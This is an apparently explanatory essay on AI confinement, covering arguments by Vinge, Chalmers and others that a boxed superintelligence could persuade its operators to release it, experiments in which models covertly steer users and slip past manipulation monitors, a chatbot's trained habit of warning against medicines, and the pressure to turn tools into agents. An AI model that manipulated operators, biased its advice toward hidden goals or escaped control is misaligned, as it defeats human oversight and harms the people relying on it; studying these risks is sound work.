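# Why useful advanced AI needs channels to the world that weaken confinement

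## The argument that a useful AI cannot be fully confined

Confinement, also known as boxing, means running an AI system so that it can affect the outside world only through outputs its operators permit. Engineers and philosophers have discussed it since the 1980s as a precaution for machines whose behaviour nobody can yet predict, above all for superintelligence, an AI system far better than any human at nearly all intellectual work. A machine with no way to affect the outside world could do no damage there. The standard objection, almost as old as the idea, is that such a machine would also be useless, and that any channel that makes it useful also gives it a way to act on the people outside.

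Suppose a drug company runs a powerful AI system on a computer in a locked room, with no network connection. Staff load in everything known about a protein involved in a lung disease and ask for ten molecules that might block it. The system prints ten chemical structures, and a technician carries the page out. That page is an output channel, meaning any route by which something the system does reaches people, machines or other AI systems. If the page is the only such route, the system is confined. But a team of chemists will spend the next year working on the molecules it lists. The company will test them in cell cultures and then in animals, and if all goes well, patients will take one as a drug.

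A channel can be unintentional. If people in the corridor can tell from the noise of the cooling fans how hard the machine is working, the fans are an output channel too, and the confinement is incomplete.

So far the system is an oracle, an AI system that is only allowed to answer questions. The company might instead connect it to the laboratory's records, so that it follows results as they arrive and recommends which compound to try next, while chemists make the decisions and do the work. It would then be tool AI, a system that informs or recommends and leaves every action to people. The two categories overlap, because a chemist can treat an oracle's answer as a recommendation. An agent chooses and carries out actions towards a goal over many steps. Given the goal of finding a treatment, an agent would order reagents, run the laboratory robots, read the measurements and change its plan,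 with people checking on it occasionally. Each purchase order and robot command is a further channel to the world, though the oracle's printed answer was already enough to get a molecule made.

### Drexler's sealed laboratory and Vinge's captive

The hopeful view of confinement began with machinery. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that made nanotechnology famous, K. Eric Drexler outlined a sealed laboratory for assemblers, hypothetical machines that build things molecule by molecule. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* explains why such a laboratory might be safe. A large laboratory would fit in a few cubic microns. A wall one centimetre thick around a device one micron across would be ten thousand times as thick as the device is wide, equivalent to a wall kilometres thick around a person. A spark of static electricity could incinerate the device, and with these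 safeguards, on this view, a researcher could build anything inside.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge attributed a similar hope about minds to Drexler. According to Vinge, Drexler expected superhuman intelligence in the near future and thought it a threat, but held that rules or physical confinement would let people examine its results and use them safely. Vinge described this as the statistician I. J. Good's position "with a dose of caution". Good had written in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Good's proviso already requires an output channel, because somebody must listen to the machine and act on what they hear.

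Confining an intelligent system is harder than the comparison with assemblers suggests. The danger with an assembler is that a physical object escapes, but researchers want only knowledge from the laboratory, so a thick wall with a data cable through it can stop the object and let the knowledge out. People want information from an intelligent system, but information is also the system's most likely means of doing harm, so a thicker wall doesn't separate the benefit from the danger.

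Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and argued separately against relying on physical confinement and on rules. In his thought experiment about physical confinement, you are shut in your house with only limited data access to the outside, and your masters think a million times more slowly than you do. Vinge had "little doubt" that over some years of your own time you could devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. While a supervisor spent three minutes reading one page, you would have nearly six years to plan the next. Vinge guessed that a mind that fast would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but two weeks would be some 38,000 years to the mind itself.

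The words "helpful advice" come from the NASA text. In Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), a second text of the essay and probably the revision that *Whole Earth Review* printed that winter, the captive comes up only with "a way to escape". An escape could exploit a flaw in the confinement that a careful operator can repair. But the masters keep the captive for its advice, so they cannot cut off that advice without defeating their purpose. The NASA wording therefore contains an argument about usefulness that the other wording leaves out.

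Vinge's story gets much of its force from readers picturing themselves as the captive, who therefore wants to leave and already knows how people think. A fast machine need not have that wish or that knowledge. Vinge also observed that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, might never arrive at a human insight. He meant that real superintelligence would be more than a human mind speeded up, and that most speculation therefore underrates it. But the example also shows that speed multiplies existing abilities without supplying missing ones. Vinge's "little doubt" that the captive would get free is an intuition, plausible where the guards are ordinary people, but he gave no mechanism.

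Vinge argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman system safe would also make it clearly inferior to unrestricted versions, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous models. He was writing about restrictions inside the machine's mind, but the argument extends fairly easily to restrictions on outputs, since a system that may only print ten structures will lose to one that may also run the experiments.

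### Chalmers on the leakproof singularity

Seventeen years later, the philosopher of mind Chalmers (2010) examined the case for confinement more systematically in *The Singularity*. He considered creating advanced AI inside a virtual world and studying it there before giving it any access to ours. Ideally, nothing would leak out of that world, but Chalmers judged this ideal "impossible, or at least pointless". To be useful or even interesting to us, a system must have some effect on us. At the very least we must observe it, which lets information from its world reach and affect us. A system that nobody observes may stay confined, but there would be no reason to run it.

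That much holds for any system, however intelligent, but Chalmers then added a consideration that depends on intelligence. The people who build the virtual world will presumably keep some way to open it, and many of the benefits of advanced AI may come from opening it. The system therefore doesn't need to break out if it can persuade somebody to release it. It could describe the diseases it would cure if released, and the people who will die in the coming days if it isn't. A system far beyond human ability could work out from human psychology which messages would persuade people.

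Even if its observers never talk to it, Chalmers argued, a system that has read human texts can model them and behave in ways that lead them to release it. A serious attempt at a leakproof world would therefore also have to keep information from leaking in. Its designers could not talk to the system or give it facts about people, and they would have to minimize quirks from which it could infer that somebody designed its surroundings. Developers of language models have done the opposite by training their systems on enormous quantities of human writing.

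Chalmers concluded that if one of the most advanced systems is confined to a virtual world, "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will". He was more hopeful about earlier systems, at or somewhat above human level. He thought it reasonable to expect at least an initial period in which people could observe them without handing over control, and he considered virtual worlds almost certainly safer than building AI with a physical body. If the systems looked benign, their makers could lower the barriers in stages, allowing limited communication first and connections to physical devices later.

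In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a later response to commentators, Chalmers noted that computer security has an earlier version of the problem, the confinement problem that Butler Lampson posed in 1973. He also doubted the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's view that people should never release such a system, even with reason to think it benign. He wrote that someone will probably produce an unconfined system anyway, and that it is presumably better if the first one is benign. On this view, confinement gives people time to examine a system.

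### The argument in steps

Put together, these considerations make an argument of six steps.

1. A confined system affects the outside world only through outputs its operators permit.
2. A system is useful to people only if something outside it goes differently because of what it does: somebody learns something, makes a different decision or gets a task done.
3. So a useful confined system has at least one permitted output that changes the outside world.
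4. If the system is capable enough, any output that is useful also gives it enough influence to do serious harm.
5. Wider outputs make a system more useful, and competition leads developers to keep widening them.
6. So useful advanced systems have dangerous influence even under confinement, and they gain more of it over time.

The argument combines three separate claims. Steps 1 to 3 amount to claim (a), that a system with no output is of no use. Step 4 is claim (b), that any useful output gives a capable system dangerous influence. Step 5 is claim (c), that competition pushes operators to widen the outputs they allow. People often assert all three together, and because (a) is nearly certain, (b) and (c) then seem more certain than they are.

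Claim (a) is close to true by definition. Anyone who understands the terms "confined" and "useful" will accept it, apart from a few odd cases. A sealed machine might deter a rival country merely by existing, or its owner might care about the welfare of simulated creatures inside it, but these exceptions don't apply to uses such as drug development. The claim is hard to dispute because it is so weak. A single yes-or-no answer about one molecule would satisfy it, and so would unrestricted access to the internet. It rules out complete confinement of a useful system but doesn't settle whether such a system could be almost completely confined, which is what an operator would like to know.

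Claim (b) is much stronger. Because it says "any", a single design whose output is useful but too limited to do serious harm would refute it, at least for the job that design performs. To do harm through a printed page of ten chemical structures, the system would have to propose a molecule that passes the company's tests and injures patients later, or supply such good lists for so long that the company stops testing carefully. The first route depends on the chemistry and on how well the system can predict the tests, and the second depends on how people come to trust a source that is usually right. Neither question can be settled by analyzing the word "useful". Chalmers argued for (b) in the case where it is easiest to believe, a vastly superhuman system that can communicate with its keepers or at least knows a good deal about them, and he expected weaker systems to be easier to confine. The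 strength of (b) therefore varies with the system's ability, the width of the channel and the habits of whoever reads the output. Measurements of how much advice influences people are directly relevant to it.

The early writers offered forecasts in support of claim (c). Vinge thought that the economic, military and even artistic advantages of advances in automation were so compelling that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Chalmers expected competition to push people towards ignoring safety constraints. He reported a discussion with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, who agreed that the United States would not try to prevent advanced AI because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. He used similar reasoning against the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's proposal for an "AI Nanny", a system that would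 stop others from building advanced AI until people understood the risks. Chalmers replied that such a system would be harder to build than an ordinary one of equal intelligence, so by the time it was ready somebody would have an ordinary system at the next level of intelligence.

Drug regulation is a counterexample to the general pattern. Drug companies would all gain a great deal by selling untested molecules, but regulators forbid it to all of them at once, and the restriction has lasted for decades. Vinge would presumably answer that no regulator has authority over every country, which may be right for weapons but is less clearly right for chatbots. Some customers will also pay for narrower outputs. A hospital, for example, might prefer a system that cannot prescribe. A conversation at West Point is weaker evidence on (c) than economic arguments for agents and the record of what developers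 have released.

The two empirical claims also back each other up. If (b) is true in full strength, (c) hardly matters, because even the narrowest useful output is dangerous and widening it only adds to the danger. If (b) fails for narrow outputs, so that the printed page is reasonably safe, the case against confinement rests on (c), the claim that operators won't stay with the page even though they could. A defender of confinement therefore has to find outputs that are both safe and useful, and then explain why people would settle for them.

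### When influence does harm

Even if all three claims are true, a useful system is not necessarily dangerous. The drug company paid for the system's influence on its research. If the ten molecules are the best ten to try, the system has redirected a year of other people's work to everyone's benefit. A user with bad intentions can do harm even with an accurate answer. Otherwise, influence becomes harmful when the system makes mistakes, is biased or has aims of its own.

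Ordinary errors, bias and a system's own aims call for different precautions. The company's tests exist to catch ordinary errors, such as a molecule that turns out to be toxic. A biased system errs in one direction. If its training rewarded structures that chemists liked the look of, it will keep proposing those, and the same chemists are poorly placed to notice. A system with its own aims is a harder problem because it could deliberately choose the harmful molecule that the tests are least likely to catch. The width of the channel matters most in this last case, since the system can use every extra choice it is allowed to make to serve its own aims.

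Neither Vinge nor Chalmers showed that advanced systems will have such aims. Vinge introduced them by asking readers to imagine themselves locked up. Chalmers adopted as a working assumption that AI systems have goals and preferences, and allowed that this might be "a sort of anthropomorphism". He thought AI that answers questions and has no goals of its own might pose fewer risks in the hands of a responsible controller, but he doubted that people would stop at building such systems. High intelligence also does not settle what a system's aims would be. Chalmers contrasted David Hume's view that a perfectly rational being can have any values with Immanuel Kant's view that a fully rational being would also be moral. He leaned towards Hume's view, under which operators could not infer from a system's intelligence whether it wants to get out, but he was not certain.

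But that ignorance is the usual reason for confining a system. Operators who knew that its aims were good would have much less need to confine it. If claim (b) holds, confinement gives them little protection in the one case they designed it for, and they have to make the system safe in another way, by finding out what its aims are or by checking its answers without having to trust it.

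## How advice changes the world without any other means of action

A text answer affects the world when somebody reads it, believes it at least in part, and does something they would otherwise not have done. Often they pass it on, so the person who finally acts has never seen the answer. At the drug company, a patient who takes a compound in a trial may not know that the AI system suggested it on a printed page. If the answer is a forecast, people's reactions may change whether it comes true. But any of these steps can fail. Staff may never read the page, or may read it and continue with the compounds they already preferred. The danger of a system that can only answer questions depends partly on how often its answers lead people to act, and researchers have measured parts of this process.

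### A chatbot before the doctor's appointment

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest record of such a chain. It reports a month-long experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in the summer of 2025. Some patients who booked an appointment online received a link to a chatbot, built on a general-purpose language model, that would discuss their symptoms before the visit. The chatbot only talked to patients, and doctors still wrote every prescription and ordered every test.

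The researchers randomly split the hospital's 179 outpatient doctors into groups of 117 and 62. In the larger group, a random half of the patients received the link, so patients with and without it saw the same doctors. No patients in the smaller group received the link. The researchers could compare them with the patients in the larger group who didn't receive it, to check whether doctors who met chatbot users began to treat their other patients differently. The sample included 11,666 completed visits in the larger group and 6,010 in the smaller.

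Patients used the chatbot in only 17% of visits with a link. Even so, offering it lowered the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, against an average of 87%, and raised the share that included a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, against an average of 23%. Prescriptions for traditional Chinese medicine and antibiotics both fell. Spending on medicines dropped somewhat, but total spending did not detectably change.

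The offer presumably affected only the patients who opened the chatbot. In every hundred visits with the offer, about 17 involved the chatbot, and four to five fewer ended with a prescription than without the offer. On that assumption, dividing the drop in prescriptions by the share of visits that involved the chatbot gives a reduction of about 27 percentage points among users. The same calculation gives a 16-point increase in testing. These estimates apply only to the kind of patient who accepts such an offer, and in this hospital those patients were more often young, male and employed.

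The conversation logs show that the push came from the chatbot. Patients mentioned medicines in 11% of their messages and tests in fewer than 9%, but the chatbot brought up each of them in nearly 60% of its replies. It attached a warning to 70% of its mentions of ordinary medicines and to roughly 90% of its mentions of antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended tests without a warning 94.5% of the time. Nobody had set out to reduce prescribing in Sichuan. Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to caution that developers train into their models, partly to protect users and partly to protect themselves. A developer can be sued over a bad drug recommendation, whereas patients and the health system bear the cost of an unnecessary test. When the researchers sent the patients' opening messages to six other widely used models, all six showed the same pattern.

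The legal motive is an inference, since a careful doctor who could not examine the patient might also suggest a test before a drug. But medical evidence alone is unlikely to explain why the six models differed so widely in how often they recommended medicines without a caution, from 10% of mentions to 56%. The motive matters little for confinement, because a habit left over from training, with no plan behind it, still led to roughly 270 fewer visits with a prescription in a single month at one hospital.

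The chatbot had this effect through doctors who had taken no part in the conversations and did not know about the experiment. About four in five of the chatbot users who answered a survey said they had told the doctor about it. The changes occurred mainly with doctors who said they valued what patients had learnt elsewhere, and were largely absent with doctors who thought patients should strictly follow instructions. A human intermediary can evidently block this kind of influence, but a doctor who disregards everything a patient has read will also block anything useful in it.

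Patients without the link received the same treatment whether or not their doctor was seeing chatbot users, and the two groups of doctors practised alike after the experiment ended. But fewer than one in ten of a doctor's online patients had used the chatbot, so heavier use might still change doctors' habits. For patients who had received the link, the effect on testing may have lasted. Three to six months later, their visits were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test, though this result was marginal, and the difference in prescribing had disappeared.

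It is unclear whether the patients were better off. Overprescribing is a long-standing problem in Chinese hospitals, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary. But in a survey that only 13% of patients answered, 84.5% of respondents with the link said they intended to follow the doctor's orders in full, compared with about 90% of the others.

### How far people move towards advice

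Outside settings like hospitals, where records show what people did, researchers often have to ask people whether they followed advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, a study at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They recruited 2,302 people and had most of them talk for twenty minutes with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular models, about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% said they had followed its advice. They reported following advice about as often when an automated rater judged its consequences serious as when it judged them trivial.

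That figure probably far overstates the effect of the advice. In a comparison group that chatted with the model about hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed its advice. As Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge, people may misremember what they did or give the answer that sounds best. Some presumably already planned to do what the model advised. The 16-point gap between the groups is harder to explain in these ways, but it compares two kinds of conversation with an AI and leaves out people who had none. The advice also did little good, since after two to three weeks people who had discussed a personal problem felt no better than those who had discussed their hobbies.

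In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of AI advice without relying on self-report. They asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, with a real cash bonus that depended on how the portfolio performed in a simulation. Each participant then saw a portfolio recommended by an AI system and could revise their own. Two OpenAI models from spring 2024 had produced one portfolio each from the same table of figures, one aggressive and one cautious, and participants were randomly assigned to see one of them.

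To measure the influence, the researchers drew a line from the cautious portfolio, at 0, to the aggressive one, at 1, and located each participant's portfolio along it. If *c* and *a* are the two recommended lists of percentages and *p* is the participant's list, the position is (*a* − *c*)·(*p* − *c*) / |*a* − *c*|². The two groups would have finished one unit apart if everyone had copied the advice, and in the same place, apart from chance differences, if everyone had ignored it. After adjusting for participants' starting portfolios, the groups finished 0.37 units apart. About four in five participants changed their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the advice, going about half way.

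People's response to the advice had little to do with its merit. The aggressive advice led people to take more risk for more expected return, but Choi and colleagues found no detectable difference in return per unit of risk. More than a quarter of participants believed that their original portfolio beat the recommendation on both risk and return, and they directed less of their revision towards the advice, though the belief was true for only 3%. A short explanation of the recommendation also made no detectable difference. If these had been real pensions, the risk people carried into retirement would have depended partly on which of two models made the recommendation.

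In another experiment, advice seems not to have changed people's decisions. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, and promised to carry out the winner's decision. Some people first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI adviser far more trustworthy and convincing than the human one. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and chance could easily account for differences of that size. With roughly 150 people in each group, the evidence for no effect was only weak to moderate, and the experiment could have missed a shift of a few pounds.

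The most likely explanation is that the adviser wasn't steering users toward any particular choice. Its instructions described the decision and asked it to stay on the topic. When the researchers put the choice to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, when it named a sum, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost exactly what the human advisers suggested. It also endorsed what the user was already inclined to do in 87% of conversations. An adviser that adapts to each user conveys few preferences of its own, whereas the pension recommendations were fixed before anybody saw them.

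AI models can increase donations when they are instructed to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and the AI was more than three times as effective at raising real money for Save the Children. The canvassers had to work in typed chat, which must have put them at a disadvantage. Still, the contrast suggests that Maier and colleagues' donation result reflects an agreeable adviser more than any general resistance to advice from machines.

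### Persuasion by volume

Much of a model's power to change opinions comes from how much information it can supply. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 models tried to change people's minds on political issues. The experiments compared eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Packing the conversation with facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points on a hundred-point scale, compared with 8.3 when the model was only told to be persuasive. The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions. Personal information about the listener added less than a point. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

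The conditions that produced more claims also tended to produce less accurate ones. In one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the model was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also told one model to make things up. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making many claims, not what persuades people. This is only mildly reassuring, because a listener who receives twenty-five claims in nine minutes can't check many of them, and people often miss errors even when they are looking for them.

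If an AI's persuasiveness depends on how much it writes, operators may be able to reduce it by limiting the AI's output. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. In a second round, the researchers coached the debaters on the system that had beaten them and tested a version of the AI limited to human length and speed. The restricted AI and the coached debaters were about equally persuasive.

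Slowing the AI's replies and cutting their length by more than four-fifths, to around fifty words, removed less than a third of its effect on people's opinions. The unrestricted AI shifted opinions by about 14 points compared with a neutral chat. The restricted one shifted them by nearly ten, which matched the best human persuaders in the experiment.

Changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models urge people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points in two experiments. But the approaches that changed the most opinions did not gather the most signatures, and supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the worst of eight ways to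 get a signature. The gains in signing also came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause. Studies of opinion may therefore be a poor guide to what an AI system can get people to do. The petition results are also limited, because participants were paid to take part in the conversation and signing takes very little effort.

### Advisers with a hidden goal

Google DeepMind has come closer to testing an adviser with an undisclosed purpose. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave the company's Gemini 3 Pro model covert goals in experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Its goal might be to steer a user towards a risky investment fund or towards one of two food supplements. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt. In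 another, they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. A comparison group read cards slanted towards the same choice.

On public policy and investment, the model generally changed more minds than the cards did, and in the investment task more people staked bonus money on the strategy they had settled on. On health, the model reversed people's preferences more often than the cards only when it was instructed to manipulate. With the goal alone, it was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had. Neither version reliably changed what people did about their health. Akbulut and colleagues also found broad differences between India and the other two countries, so a result from one population may not hold in another.

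In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of replies when instructed to use them and in 8.8% when given only the goal, yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they influenced. A monitor that looked for appeals to guilt and fear would have flagged the first version far more often and missed most of the second version's influence.

### Talking the operators round

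Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered the extreme case in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), a paper on how to control an oracle. They argued that a capable oracle could exploit its operators through social engineering, the security term for attacks on people instead of machines, such as posing as a technician to get an employee to read out a password. Such an oracle might persuade its operators to release it, much as Chalmers feared. They still thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI, though potentially dangerous.

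People often support this argument with five games played by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Beginning in 2002, he played a confined AI in typed conversations with volunteers who were sure they would never let one out. The volunteers had to keep talking for at least two hours but could refuse to let the AI out for any reason, and Yudkowsky could not offer real-world bribes. By his own account, he won the first three games, lost the next two and then stopped. He never released the transcripts. The volunteers had selected themselves, and only some money depended on their decision. The games are anecdotal evidence that confident people can be persuaded.

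In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would shift opinions by about 1.6 points more. On that trend, a hundredfold increase would add roughly three points, far too little to let a model talk anybody into anything. Training methods may matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that probably differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Neither figure can safely be extrapolated to a superintelligence. Both are also averages over thousands of strangers, whereas an oracle might need to persuade a single operator only once.

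Unlike the participants in these experiments, the operators can know in advance what the system may try, and no one operator needs the power to release it. Releasing it would also be a far more serious act than anything in the experiments, which involved petitions, small sums of money and everyday decisions. But the operators would consult the system for months, while the experiments mostly measured one short conversation. In that time, the operators might learn its faults or come to trust it too much.

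People may also be less wary of advice than of action. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, offered 121 people a choice of AI advisers for everyday dilemmas. Participants most often wanted to ask an adviser that reasoned from their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. In imagined follow-up tasks, 12% declined to consult any of the advisers, while 38% declined to let any of them act on their behalf. The study was small and the choices were hypothetical, but the results fit the common view that advice is harmless compared with action.

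In all the experiments on persuasion and manipulation, the researchers supplied the goal. The results are good evidence that a model can influence people when instructed to, but they are no evidence that it would form such a goal by itself or keep to one across months of unrelated questions. A system that did could give sound advice nearly all the time and bias only the rare answer that affected its goal, a method that none of these experiments tested.

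Even a consistent bias in advice is hard to notice for the people it affects. The doctors in Sichuan did notice something, since those whose patients had the chatbot guessed that 25% of their patients had used AI before the visit, while the other doctors guessed 16%. But it took a randomized comparison of nearly 12,000 visits to establish that the chatbot led to about five fewer prescriptions per hundred visits. A drug company that asks its oracle each question only once has no comparison group for detecting such a bias.

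## Why developers turn tools into agents

A developer worried about these risks could sell an AI that only gives advice. People would carry out every action and could refuse any that looked wrong. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that advanced AI would probably take this form anyway. Other writers predicted that developers would build agents, as they now have, but gave quite different reasons.

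### Google Maps as a model for advanced AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised the institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. Karnofsky's main example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow, adjust or ignore that route. The program has no goal of its own to advance, so Karnofsky saw no reason for it to trick anybody.

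*Tools versus agents*, a discussion of the proposal, repeats Karnofsky's definitions of the two kinds of system. Both first calculate which action would most increase a chosen quantity. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while an agent carries out the action. A system asked to prevent human suffering might produce one plan to kill everybody and another to cure all diseases. If the system is a tool, a person can reject the first plan. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate calculation from action in nearly all modern software, and that a general-purpose tool could be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than an agent.

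Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, answered on the institute's behalf that the summary is hard to make safe. A system has to choose among possible explanations, and somebody has to tell it what counts as a good one. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system, built to give people accurate beliefs, replies that death is certain and near. The patient commits suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the designers reward good outcomes instead of accurate beliefs, the system may tell people falsehoods that lead to whatever it counts as good. Yudkowsky claimed only that the English phrase "just make suggestions" is far from a safe design, not that any one of these failures was certain.

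Karnofsky had also expected developers to build tools because most software already works by making suggestions. Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without human approval. For example, computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mixture without anyone's permission. He argued that people overestimate how often software makes suggestions because they rarely notice when it acts on its own. In his view, requiring human approval is usually more trouble than it is worth, except where people can still do something that the machine can't.

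These examples show that people readily hand over small, routine decisions, but they are weaker evidence that people will hand over large ones. A fuel controller can do very little besides change the fuel mixture, and its engineers know roughly what will happen when it does.

### The slowest step

The independent writer Gwern made a fuller case that tools would lose to agents in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, with one commercial argument and one about intelligence. The commercial argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If one step takes a fraction *f* of a process's time, speeding up all the other steps can make the process at most 1/*f* times faster. In a trading firm where human approval accounts for half the delay, better software can at most double the speed of trading.

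As the AI improves, waiting for people therefore takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose each round of the drug company's search takes ten days, nine for the AI system's calculations and one for a chemist to review its recommendation. Skipping the review would save a tenth of the time. If a better system finishes its calculations in an hour, the round takes just over a day, and skipping the review would save nearly all of that time.

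People may also stop improving the result. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which a person and a computer play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters won by leaving most of the play to programs and choosing well among the moves the programs suggested. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. People now contribute mainly by preparing opening moves. Someone who only approves a machine's choices also loses practice, and so becomes worse at noticing the bad ones.

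Gwern added that customers want results and put up with advice as a substitute. For example, people who ask for directions want to reach their destination and would rather not drive at all. Gwern allowed that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

The pressure to turn tools into agents depends on the work. If the drug company has to grow cells for two weeks to test each compound, cutting out the chemist's day saves only about 7% of the time. A clinical trial can take years, so cutting out a committee's afternoon of approval saves almost nothing. Chess and share trading give quick results, and everybody agrees on what counts as winning, but a drug company that dismissed its reviewers might not discover its mistake until patients fell ill.

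### Learning by acting

Gwern's argument about intelligence is that systems learn better when they can act, so the best adviser will be an agent. This would matter even if customers were content with advice. Part of the argument is almost a matter of logic, because an agent can always behave like a tool by only communicating. The best possible agent is therefore at least as good as the best possible tool, provided, Gwern adds, that it has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

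The more substantial reason is that a system can learn faster when it chooses its own data. Suppose a drug company wants to find the dose above which a compound becomes toxic, to within a thousandth of the range it is considering. If somebody else picks the test doses at random, the system will need about a thousand results. If it picks them itself, it can find the answer in ten tests by testing the middle of the range, discarding the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeating. In problems like this, reducing the error to ε takes about 1/ε results with random data but only about log(1/ε) with chosen data. Gwern took this comparison from Burr Settles's 2010 survey of active learning, in which a system selects its own data. The savings are usually smaller in practice because real experiments are noisy and few questions are this simple.

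Gwern found similar gains throughout AI research. Neural networks perform better when they can choose which parts of an input to focus on and how long to work on a hard question. Automated searches can also improve a network's design and training settings. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, first learnt to predict moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and trying positions that weren't in the records.

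However, most of these choices affect only what happens inside the computer. A system can decide how long to think, or which stored example to study next, and still print its answer on a single page. AlphaGo could improve without any connection to the outside world because a computer can simulate Go perfectly. The argument therefore gives developers a good reason to use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its own actions. But it supports widening the system's outputs only when the system needs data that nobody has and no simulation can supply.

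Drug discovery needs data from laboratory experiments because nobody can simulate a human body well enough to replace them. A system that chose its own experiments would probably learn faster than one that received whatever results the chemists happened to have. A chemist could still approve each experiment, but waiting for approval would then limit the system's overall speed, as Amdahl's law describes.

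### A plan that includes the planner

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2012 paper on controlling oracles, described how a tool might become an agent even if its developer had not intended it. He imagined asking a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources its owner controls. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be more capable than anything else the owner has, so for almost any goal the best plan is likely to involve running the tool as an agent. This might not be explicit in the plan. The plan could involve people copying the software into another system, or lead them to consult the tool so often, and follow it so faithfully, that they were in effect acting for it.

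The "want" in Armstrong's title can be taken figuratively, since a tool that searches thoroughly for effective plans could find the plan of turning it into an agent without preferring to be one. This can happen only if the search includes such plans. Google Maps compares only routes, so it would not find a plan to let it drive the car. In the discussion that followed, one reader objected that a tool told to do a limited job and stop would not go on to become an agent. The reply was that a tool can recommend the plan and stop, leaving people to carry it out. A participant also conceded that the argument described a toy case and that extending it to real systems would be "a much longer project".

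Developers have turned tools into agents without a machine suggesting it. Another reader asked how anyone would stop people from giving a tool a little more autonomy at a time, since each step would look sensible when they took it. Coding assistants developed in much this way.

### What an economy of agents might be worth

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, tried to estimate what is at stake commercially for RAND, an American policy research organisation. The study compares two imaginary economies that start out identical in 2025. In "Tool World", AI can only assist people. In "Agent World", AI systems work at least as well as people, and firms can add more of them by buying more computers. Both economies produce output *Y* from physical capital *K*, technology *A* and labour *L*:

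*Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × *L*)^0.65

In Tool World, the workforce *L* includes only humans and grows by well under 1% a year. In Agent World, the effective workforce is *L* + *ωN*, where *N* is the number of AI agents and each agent does the work of *ω* humans, with *ω* ranging from one to ten. Doubling the effective workforce raises output by about 57%, even before anyone builds more factories. The supply of agents grows as firms buy computing hardware, which gets 15% cheaper every year.

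Technology improves through research, but new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. A tool increases a human researcher's output by 10% to 90%, while an agent can do research itself and does the work of one to 20 people. Starting sometime between 2026 and 2030, agents can also help produce more agents, so their numbers can grow faster than the stock of hardware.

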